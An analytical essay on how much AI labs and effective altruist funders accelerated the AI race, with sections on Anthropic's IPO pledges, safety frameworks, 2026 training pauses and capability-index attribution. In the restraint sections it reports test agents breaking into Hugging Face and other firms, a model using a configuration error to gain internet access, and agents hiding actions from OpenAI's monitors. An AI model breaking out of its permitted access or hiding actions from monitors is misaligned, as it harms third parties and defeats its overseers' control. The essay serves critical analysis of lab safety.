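The fraction that passes to the field is harder to estimate. One way to estimate it is to spread a company's own contribution over its life. Company A in the earlier example brought AI forward by four months, given that the other two companies existed. If it did so at a steady rate over five years, each month without A would have delayed the field by 4/60, or one fifteenth, of a month.

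No real company works at such a steady rate. Anthropic was behind the frontier for most of 2021 and 2022, so a delay there would have made almost no difference to it. But the rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot seems to have made OpenAI launch ChatGPT about three and a half months early. If Anthropic had been five months further behind, there might have been no rumour. In that one episode, most of Anthropic's delay would have become a delay for the field. No investor could have foreseen this in 2021, so it matters more for estimating harm than for assigning blame.

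FTX's investment probably had the highest additionality of the three. It was four times as much as Anthropic had raised before, and it came before ChatGPT made investors eager. Google put in about $300 million within a year, which suggests that Anthropic could have raised much of the money elsewhere, but later. The grant to OpenAI probably had the lowest additionality, at least if we count only the money. The additionality of Anthropic's first round is harder to judge, because its investors also vouched for the company.

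A funder's share of the speedup is already included in the company's share, so adding the two counts it twice. If lab A brought AI forward by four months, AI would have arrived four months later without the lab, but only two weeks later without its investor, because the lab would still have started, just late. The two-week figure is the one to use when judging the investor's decision. A critic who attributes four months to Anthropic, half a month to Tallinn and half a month to whoever advised its first employees to join has counted five months of speedup when there were only four.

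### Tallinn and his critics

Tallinn defended his investment in Anthropic in an online discussion with critics. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and said he was open to improving it. But he thought any better policy would have to account for three facts. Prominent founders raise money easily, so if he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start. The amount he gives away depends on how rich he is. And safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is when shares in an AI company should be worth the most.

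The first of these claims fits the record fairly well. In early 2022, before ChatGPT, Adept raised $65 million and Inflection AI raised $225 million, mostly from ordinary investors. Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, so they could presumably have raised money from ordinary investors too. Tallinn thinks they might even have got a better price that way. He thinks they chose investors like him because they didn't want venture capitalists' demand for profit to shape their early strategy.

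If so, his money affected who owned Anthropic more than when it started. That defence is reasonable, but it is harder to reconcile with his reported motives. According to CNBC, as relayed by NDTV Profit, he wanted to support a company that put safety first and did not expect the investment to be profitable, so a plan to spend the proceeds can't have been his main reason for investing. And if he thought his money would help a careful lab, he must have thought it would make some difference. He can still argue that it made Anthropic more careful without making it faster, but that is a narrower claim than that the company would have got the same money anyway.

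Tallinn conceded that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, under which people should choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the way they do. He had in mind a comment by Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk and had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

Dai replied that he hadn't relied on that theory. He suspects that very few people reason so alike that one person's choice is evidence of another's, in which case the theory gives nearly the same advice as ordinary reasoning. His own reasons were that he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought made a catastrophe more likely, or become biased in the company's favour. Tallinn therefore conceded more than Dai was asking for. The concession still has some force if safety-minded investors are a small group who talk to each other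 and follow similar policies, as Tallinn says he, Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit he co-founded) have done.

The critics' better reply is that a venture capitalist could have replaced Tallinn's money but could not have assured worried researchers that Anthropic was on their side. Tallinn agrees that investors like him may have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure. He also says he hesitated at the time because investing might signal approval, and that he discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI. Looking back, he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined.

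Critics also ask whether the safety work Tallinn pays for makes up for what Anthropic has done, and he grants that this is uncertain. The timing adds to the doubt, because any acceleration from his investment began in 2021, while much of the money may become available only now. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and he has named a lack of liquid assets as one limit on his giving. If OpenAI has an automated AI researcher by March 2028, safety groups will have little more than a year to turn that money into results. His argument that money is most useful when AI comes fast holds only if the money arrives early enough to hire people and finish research.

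### Careers and people

80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, long presented the leading labs as among the best places to work for people worried about AI. It was less sure about jobs that make models more capable. In 2022 it published anonymous answers from people in the field, who disagreed about whether to take such jobs. After several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, 80,000 Hours narrowed its OpenAI job listings, mostly to safety and security roles.

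It has continued to recommend jobs at Anthropic, which some critics consider a mistake. Defenders answer that these jobs have at least a loose connection to safety, though one concedes that its job board has also included roles, such as fine-tuning models, that could help mainly by making Anthropic more powerful.

Work loosely connected to safety can still add to the race, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 show. According to Karen Hao, one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI began in 2017 to train AI on human preferences so that it would do what people want, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. Amodei then wanted a language model good enough to discuss human values with. GPT-1 was too weak, so he and Alec Radford set out to build bigger models. The preference method later made ChatGPT pleasant to use. The safety project itself needed a more capable model, so this happened without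 anyone having to leave a safety team.

Other people did change jobs. In 2025, three staff members left Epoch AI, which Open Philanthropy funded to study where AI was heading, to start Mechanize, the maker of training environments. Karnofsky now works on safety policy at Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had written about AI risk at Open Philanthropy, also moved there in 2025.

There seems to be no complete public count of such moves. MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, has reported that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety or security. Their employers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also nonprofits and government institutes. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that more than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least 10%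 of their income to charity through Giving What We Can, an organisation close to the movement. That is equal to about 1% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 staff. The share was surely higher when the company had 40 employees, and many people who agree with effective altruism never sign a pledge.

To estimate what a training programme adds, we need to know what its graduates would have done otherwise. If 30 of 100 graduates join AI companies, but 10 of them would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20 people to those companies. If five of those 20 move into capability work, it has added five capability researchers and 15 safety researchers. This looks good on balance, since the companies employ far more people on capabilities than on safety, unless one of the five is exceptional. A few exceptional people do much of the work that changes a field, and one as important as the people who scaled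 GPT-3 could outweigh the other 19.

For this reason, the movement may well have contributed more through people than through money. Anthropic could find another investor in months, while the group that built GPT-3 was very hard to replace. However, it is uncertain how much effective altruism influenced that group's choices. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions in 2017, but he was already working on AI and might have done the same research without the movement.

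### What Anthropic's listing changes

The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The promise is voluntary and they can withdraw it, as Dagens PS notes. A separate estimate by TechCrunch covers three other sources, which UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* summarises:

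| Source | Estimated value at about $95 a share |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's matching gifts, up to three shares for each one | $53 billion |

These sums could shrink, and much of the money may not reach charities soon. The shares fell below the $83 offer price within a week, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. Some of the gifts will go into donor-advised funds, which let people give now and choose the charities later. But the amounts are very large by the movement's standards. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. The employees' pledges alone could be nearly three times as much, and TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to effective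 altruist and AI safety groups.

Many of the people best placed to judge Anthropic work for such groups or hope for their grants. If Anthropic slowed down alone and its shares fell, their future funding would fall too. The Public Benefit Fund makes this link explicit, because the stake it holds for good causes can grow by another two percentage points if Anthropic's value rises more than 50% above the offer price, to about $124.50 a share.

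Pledging shares to charity also gives employees voting power. Mowshowitz explains that they receive special votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged. Together with the founders, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Public Benefit Fund has no vote, even though it owns far more stock than most shareholders.

Some conflicts of interest are older and more personal. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. It also disclosed that both men worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei later married, and she co-founded Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists her disclosed holding as about 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, including options and stock units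 that belong to her husband.

Open Philanthropy deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure only alerts readers to a possible bias and doesn't remove it. One newcomer to AI safety has heard a few people complain that the foundation made it harder to campaign publicly for safety policies because it feared they might hurt Anthropic. That is second-hand, and nobody has produced a documented case. But because so many safety groups depend on one funder, people might keep quiet without anyone asking them to.

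Ignoring everyone with a stake would be a mistake, because it would exclude many of the people who know the companies best. Their criticism of Anthropic deserves extra weight because it could cost them money, while their praise deserves less unless outsiders can check it. Jacob Coxon's criticism also deserves extra weight, since he left before his stock vested.

People can also protect their own judgement, as Dai did by not investing. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote down what would make him quit, and decided not to count his pay or his pledged donations as reasons to stay. Charities could likewise prepare before the money arrives in spring, by publishing how much they expect from Anthropic's founders and staff and deciding what they would say in public if the company broke a safety promise.

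## Subtracting safety benefits and restraint

A developer that speeds up the race may also make it safer, and a fair comparison has to subtract that benefit from the harm. Anthropic says its example makes its rivals more careful. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their own work in 2026, which should count in their favour if it had any effect.

### The race to the top, step by step

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the race to the top does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic would instead show that responsible practices are possible and rely on "market-like forces" to spread them. This is a causal claim with four steps:

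1. One company adopts a safety practice.
2. Job candidates, customers or journalists reward the company for it.
3. Rivals adopt the practice so as not to lose out.
4. The practice makes the rivals' AI less dangerous.

The second step has little public evidence beyond Amodei's account of what he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected. He doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that copied one. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about such practices. A rival might still copy a practice because of this error, but it could drop the practice after noticing the mistake.

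### Who copied the Responsible Scaling Policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and not to release a risky model without matching safeguards. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the policy was the first of its kind, and other leading companies followed with their own versions.

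| Developer | Framework | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (draft) | February 2025 |

Government summits explain much of this timing. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit it hosted in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the third summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google published its framework a few days before the Seoul summit, and Meta and xAI published theirs just before the Paris summit.

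So rivals copied the policy, but no public record shows that they did it to win recruits or customers. Anthropic's version probably still helped, because a government can more easily ask every company to do something that one company already does. In 2025 a California law, SB 53, made such policies compulsory for large developers. If Anthropic's example contributed to that law, it has affected even companies that don't care about their reputation for safety.

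Anthropic's policy led it to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, because tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, partly because its next model, Astra, seemed likely to reach the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's own framework. This is the best evidence for the race to the top, since OpenAI wrote that framework three months after Anthropic wrote its policy, and the framework later helped cause a pause. But OpenAI also cited a serious security incident, which might have been enough to cause the pause without any framework.

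### What survived the rewrites

Anthropic has revised its policy several times. In 2023 it promised to define each new level of danger by the time its models reached the level below. Obsolete found that when Claude Opus 4 became Anthropic's first model at the third level, the company had described the fourth only in general terms and had not written the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked.

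Other revisions made the policy more precise. In March 2025 Anthropic promised new protections for any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical or biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frequent changes to safety commitments. He compares early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tests and improves, because mature research on AI risk could take decades. He suggests that critics check how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they eventually resolve the open questions they list. Karnofsky has ties to Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his argument is reasonable for rules that nobody had tried before.

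His defence fits the February 2026 rewrite less well. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That condition has nothing to do with how good the safeguards are. Leads in 2026 have often lasted only weeks, so Anthropic may never have to pause under it. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival has the same weakness.

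Anthropic's remaining commitment is mostly to publish information. It still writes safety roadmaps and risk reports, and METR reviewed two parts of its August risk report in October and November. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding rules for models it uses internally. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote the second framework to comply with SB 53.

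Companies can copy weaker rules as well as stronger ones. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to loosen its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for spreading the practice of publishing a safety framework, and probably for getting companies to adopt it sooner. It deserves little credit for its promise to pause even if rivals did not, because it withdrew that promise before having to act on it.

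### Four questions about restraint

Pacing means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they now want this, and four questions can help readers judge what they have done about it.

- What did it cost the company? A cheap act reveals little about what the company would do when more is at stake.
- Could outsiders verify it? Rivals have no reason to slow down in response to a pause they can't confirm.
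- Did rivals match it? If they didn't, they will reach the same level of capability on the same day as before.
- Did the company announce it before or after pressure? A company that acts only after a scandal may go back to its old pace once people stop paying attention.

### OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and restarted it ten days after the announcement, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

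OpenAI announced the slowdown a week after Senator Bernie Sanders asked the leading companies to stop developing AI. According to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, OpenAI would not say when the slowdown began, so outsiders can't check even the two-week figure. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had also paused some of its riskier training.

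OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had its own agents look for ways to escape, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

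On 28 September OpenAI halted the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). A halted release is easier to check than a training pause, because anyone can see that a product isn't on sale. But OpenAI released another flagship model in November, so it probably lost only a month or two of extra sales and little of its position in the race.

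The lost weeks may also overstate how much OpenAI gave up by pausing training. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position can serve customers with chips that aren't being used for training. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

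On 22 November OpenAI made a different kind of sacrifice by publishing how well its underlying models predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower numbers mean better predictions. On the logarithmic scale he uses, the model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model at about 0.76 began to produce important new mathematics. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities at around 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring AI.

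Publishing these figures put OpenAI at a disadvantage by helping rivals see where it stands, but it did not slow anything down. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft then reported a score of 0.819 on the same test data, and he urges Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too. American securities law restricts what Anthropic can say until 14 December, so the company's silence before then is weak evidence for Zarkesh's charge that distrust keeps it from cooperating.

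Perplexity also fails to capture many improvements in AI models. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 predicted text only a little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, including the shift to reasoning models. A limit based only on perplexity would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025.

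### Anthropic

Of all Anthropic's acts of restraint, holding back its Mythos model from February to June may have set it back the most, if Amodei is right about the lead it gave up. Anthropic did this before the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI later partly matched it by limiting access to Astra's most powerful hacking abilities.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access. Days earlier, researchers Jacob Coxon and Joe Benton had publicly explained why they left the company, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. By mid-October, six employees of the evaluator METR had laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.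 CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators publish.

Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both want to protect their trade secrets. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Both criticisms are fair, but the evaluators have already been useful. METR found that Anthropic's public report understated how fast its research was accelerating, which a company would be unlikely to volunteer.

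On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security and alignment work wasn't ready. The company also moved staff to security, fixed more than 18,000 security issues and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

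Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date, and that Anthropic had already told investors in its October filing about a delay of "more than a month". The earlier disclosure makes the announcement less impressive but the delay more believable, because misleading investors in such a filing risks legal trouble. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asks whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and needed its chips for the later stages. METR's staff might be able to find out, but their published reviews so far deal with other questions. Investors weren't worried. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to an Associated Press story on WSOC-TV's website, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

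Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It doesn't appear to have announced any training pause. In September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during tests in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, KTVU reports.

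Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. xAI has no comparable delay on record.

Google and Meta have let outsiders look at their internal models. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's pilot assessment, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI did not take part. All five companies have since signed the White House Accord, which calls for independent evaluation.

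Google could be delaying models without telling anyone. A secret delay can still prevent an accident, but it gives rivals no reason to slow down.

| Act in 2026 | Cost to the company | Could outsiders verify it? | Did rivals match it? | Before or after pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Part of a lead of several months, by its own estimate | Not the size of the lead | Partly, later | Before |
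| OpenAI slows training in August | Two weeks of some training | No | Anthropic, partly | After |
| OpenAI halts training in September | 11 days | Only partly | No | After |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | One flagship release | Yes, but not the reasons | No | After |
| Anthropic admits METR | Embarrassing findings, risk of leaks | Yes | OpenAI promised to | After |
| OpenAI publishes perplexity | Information useful to rivals | Partly | Microsoft | After |
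| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | Not yet | No | After, but no incident forced it |
| Anthropic waits 14 days | A few days per model | Not yet | No | After |

Anthropic's decision to let METR in does best on these questions, because it produces evidence that Anthropic doesn't control and makes other promises easier to check. OpenAI has probably stopped more training than Anthropic, but it did so after dangerous failures of its own. Those pauses show that OpenAI can respond to accidents, but they don't make up for them, because the accidents would not have happened without OpenAI.

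### Is six weeks a lot?

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Recent scores support him. Six weeks of progress at the pace of the six months to late November equals about three points on Epoch AI's index, nearly four times Claude Fable 5's lead when it took the record in June.

But this argument shows that the delay hurts Anthropic, not that it helps everyone else much. If OpenAI is level with Anthropic and keeps going, the world reaches the next level of capability on the same day. The closer the rivals are, the more a pause hurts Anthropic and the less it delays AGI. The benefit comes mainly from better security and alignment at Anthropic, which fits Gan's finding that one lab's restraint mostly makes that lab less dangerous.

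Häggström (2026) criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that AI will take over after six more generations of Claude, so six waits of 14 days would delay the catastrophe by 84 days. He considers even that estimate optimistic. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

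He gets 84 days by assuming that no progress happens during the wait. But Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them. If the new model would have made research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets them back w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
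|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

At today's pace, then, Anthropic's rule probably delays it by a few days per model. The rule would matter more if recursive self-improvement took off, which is when Amodei wants it to work. The wait also gives people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, but 14 days is short for that.

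One commenter on StanislavKrym's post treats the decision whether to stop alone as a bet. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% if it races and 60% if it stops, so stopping alone would be a mistake. But suppose its presence makes everyone hurry, which lowers the chance of a good outcome by 10 points whichever company wins. The overall chance if Anthropic races is then 60%, the same as if it stops. Racing is only a good bet if Anthropic's effect on its rivals is small, which its critics dispute.

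### Do the lost months cancel the benefits?

Some critics say a company that speeds up the race can claim no credit for safety unless its safety work achieves more than everyone else would have achieved in the lost months. This is the right test of whether the company did good overall. Suppose a company brings AGI forward by four months, and each of those months would have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. Losing them raises the chance by two points, so if the company's safety work lowers it by 1.5 points, the chance is still half a point higher overall.

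But it is the wrong test for comparing companies. A second company that brings AGI forward by two months and does nothing for safety does one point of harm, twice as much as the first. Ignoring all benefits below the threshold would make the first company look more harmful than the second.

The months are also unlikely to be equally valuable. Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from models that weak. He compares trying to do so to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, counting months overstates the damage from OpenAI's early acceleration, unless it also shortened the later stages. Critics can reply that the early months still mattered, because laws and institutions take years to build.

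But Amodei's argument makes recent acceleration look worse. Within a year, the speed-up that METR measured put Anthropic about 11 months ahead of its old trend. By his reasoning, these are the months that safety researchers need most. A six-week delay offsets about an eighth of them. OpenAI sped up too, so Anthropic isn't responsible for all of the lost time, but the comparison shows roughly how small the delay is.

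Safety benefits should be measured against the same counterfactual as harms. A defender who says that OpenAI would have built the same models without Anthropic should also ask whether OpenAI would have written a safety framework anyway, given that the British government was asking for one. Restraint can also be counted twice. If a critic uses its models' release dates to measure how much Anthropic sped up the race, the months it held Mythos back have already lowered the total, so they shouldn't be subtracted again.

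## Working the comparison through with numbers

Epoch AI publishes the release date and score of every model on its Capabilities Index, so anyone can check who set each record and when. Records capture only one of the five channels, moving the frontier, but they are a good place to start because assessing the other four takes much more judgement.

For each test in the index, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its general capability:

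expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

C is the model's capability, d is the difficulty of the test, and a sets how steep the curve is. If d is 150 and a is 0.2, a model at 150 should score 50%, a model at 155 should score 73%, and a model at 170 should score 98%. Beyond that, models' scores on the test barely differ, so comparing them requires harder tests. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, so adding new models and tests can change old scores.

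Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch intends ten points to be an equal step anywhere on it. The essay *General capability* objects that the equal steps come from modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ, and that the tests depend on the models.

### Who set the records

In the July 2026 edition of the index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a rise of 35.5 points in about three years. One way to divide the rise among companies is to credit each with the points by which its models raised the record.

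| Company | July 2026 edition | September 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Google | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 1.5 |

This is the order-of-arrival rule applied to real data, and it gives OpenAI about four fifths of the total. It also has that rule's weakness of giving the first lab all the credit, even if a rival was a month behind. In the September edition, 12.7 of OpenAI's points come from o1-mini and o1, reasoning models it released in late 2024, when DeepSeek was already working on the same idea.

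Anthropic's share halves between the July and September editions, even though both columns cover the same period. Changes in models' scores can cause this. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.8 points above GPT-5.2 Pro, the best earlier model, in July's edition but 0.1 points below it in September's.

The record for the summer of 2026 is just as uncertain. In June, Epoch AI's index put Claude Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in the July edition and 0.8 points ahead in the September edition. All these differences are much smaller than the index's margin of error.

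A different index can also change the order. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 five points above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and xAI's Grok 4.6 level with GPT-5.6 Sol. On Epoch AI's index, Grok 4.6 was about five points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, or roughly four months of progress. So whether xAI counts as a frontier developer under a three-month cut-off depends on which index we use.

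### Taking one company out

To estimate marginal contributions instead, we can delete one company's models from the September table and leave every other release date alone. Each capability level that company reached first is then dated to when the next company reached it. For example, OpenAI reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. Without OpenAI's models, Gemini 3 Pro is the first to pass that level, 103 days later.

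Deleting OpenAI delays the frontier by about 53 days, averaged over every level between GPT-4's score and GPT-5.5 Pro's. Deleting Anthropic alone or Google alone delays it by about three days.

The 53-day estimate for OpenAI is probably far too low because it counts only what OpenAI's own releases added and leaves out everything they led others to do. It assumes that DeepSeek would have released R1 on the same day if o1 had never existed, and that Google would have trained the same Gemini models without ChatGPT. Such reactions make up most of the one to two years that, by the earlier estimate, OpenAI's first demonstrations saved. The three-day estimate for Anthropic also leaves out reactions, including any pressure Anthropic put on OpenAI.

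Removing both companies from the comparison shows how much they duplicated each other. The next table gives the best remaining score on two consecutive days in June 2026, one before and one after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

| Models deleted | Best score on 8 June | Best score on 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161.7 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI's | 157.7 | 162.5 |
| Anthropic's | 161.7 | 161.7 |
| Both | 154.6 | 154.6 |

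On 8 June, OpenAI adds 7.1 points if it joins before Anthropic and 4.0 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is about 5.5. Anthropic adds 3.1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 1.6. A day later, OpenAI's value is 3.6 and Anthropic's is 4.3. One release reversed the ranking, though neither company's past work had changed, so a ranking based on a single day's leaderboard mostly reflects release timing.

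### How soon rivals caught up

If rivals took a long time to match a record, the company that set it was hard to replace. Epoch AI reports how long each model stayed on top, but a model can lose the top spot to a better one from the same company. The table therefore counts the days until a different company reached the same score.

| Record | Company | Days until another company matched it | First to match |
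|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | 352 | Anthropic |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | Anthropic | 40 | OpenAI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Anthropic | 84 | OpenAI |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | OpenAI | 130 | DeepSeek |
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI | 98 | Google |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI | 216 | Google |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI | 103 | Google |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Google | 23 | OpenAI |
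| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | OpenAI | 126 | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | OpenAI | 47 | Anthropic |

OpenAI's records lasted longer. The median wait for a rival to catch up was a little over three months across the 13 it set in this period, counting GPT-4. This fits the view that OpenAI has been harder to replace than Anthropic or Google, at least in what it releases.

Some rows are less certain than they look. In the September edition, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.15 points below o3, so o3 went unmatched for 216 days. In the July edition, the two scores were identical, which shortens that period to 84 days. GPT-4's lead is also uncertain, because the 90% interval for its score runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the bottom of that range, a model Anthropic released in August 2023 might have matched it within five months.

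The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two possible explanations for GPT-4's long lead. Either rivals needed that long to match it, or competition has become much fiercer since. If competition has become fiercer, it is risky to compare leads from different years. A 98-day lead in early 2025 may have been a greater achievement than a 352-day lead in 2023, when fewer companies were seriously competing.

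The gaps can also mislead because followers react to leaders. A company will catch up sooner if it learns from a rival's paper, distils the rival's model or sees that an approach works. The gap then shrinks even though the leader did more to speed up the field. If o1 prompted Google to put more people on reasoning models, the 98-day gap understates what OpenAI added.

A launch can also prompt a rival to release a model it has already built, as OpenAI seems to have done 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's dates. Nobody can train a flagship model in eight days, so OpenAI was clearly about to reach that level anyway. That makes Fable 5.2 highly replaceable, unless Anthropic's earlier models had already sped OpenAI up.

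The gaps leave out unreleased models. GPT-5.5 Pro's 47-day lead ended when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and partners were already using it to find software flaws, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Epoch AI's table lists an early version of Mythos without a score.

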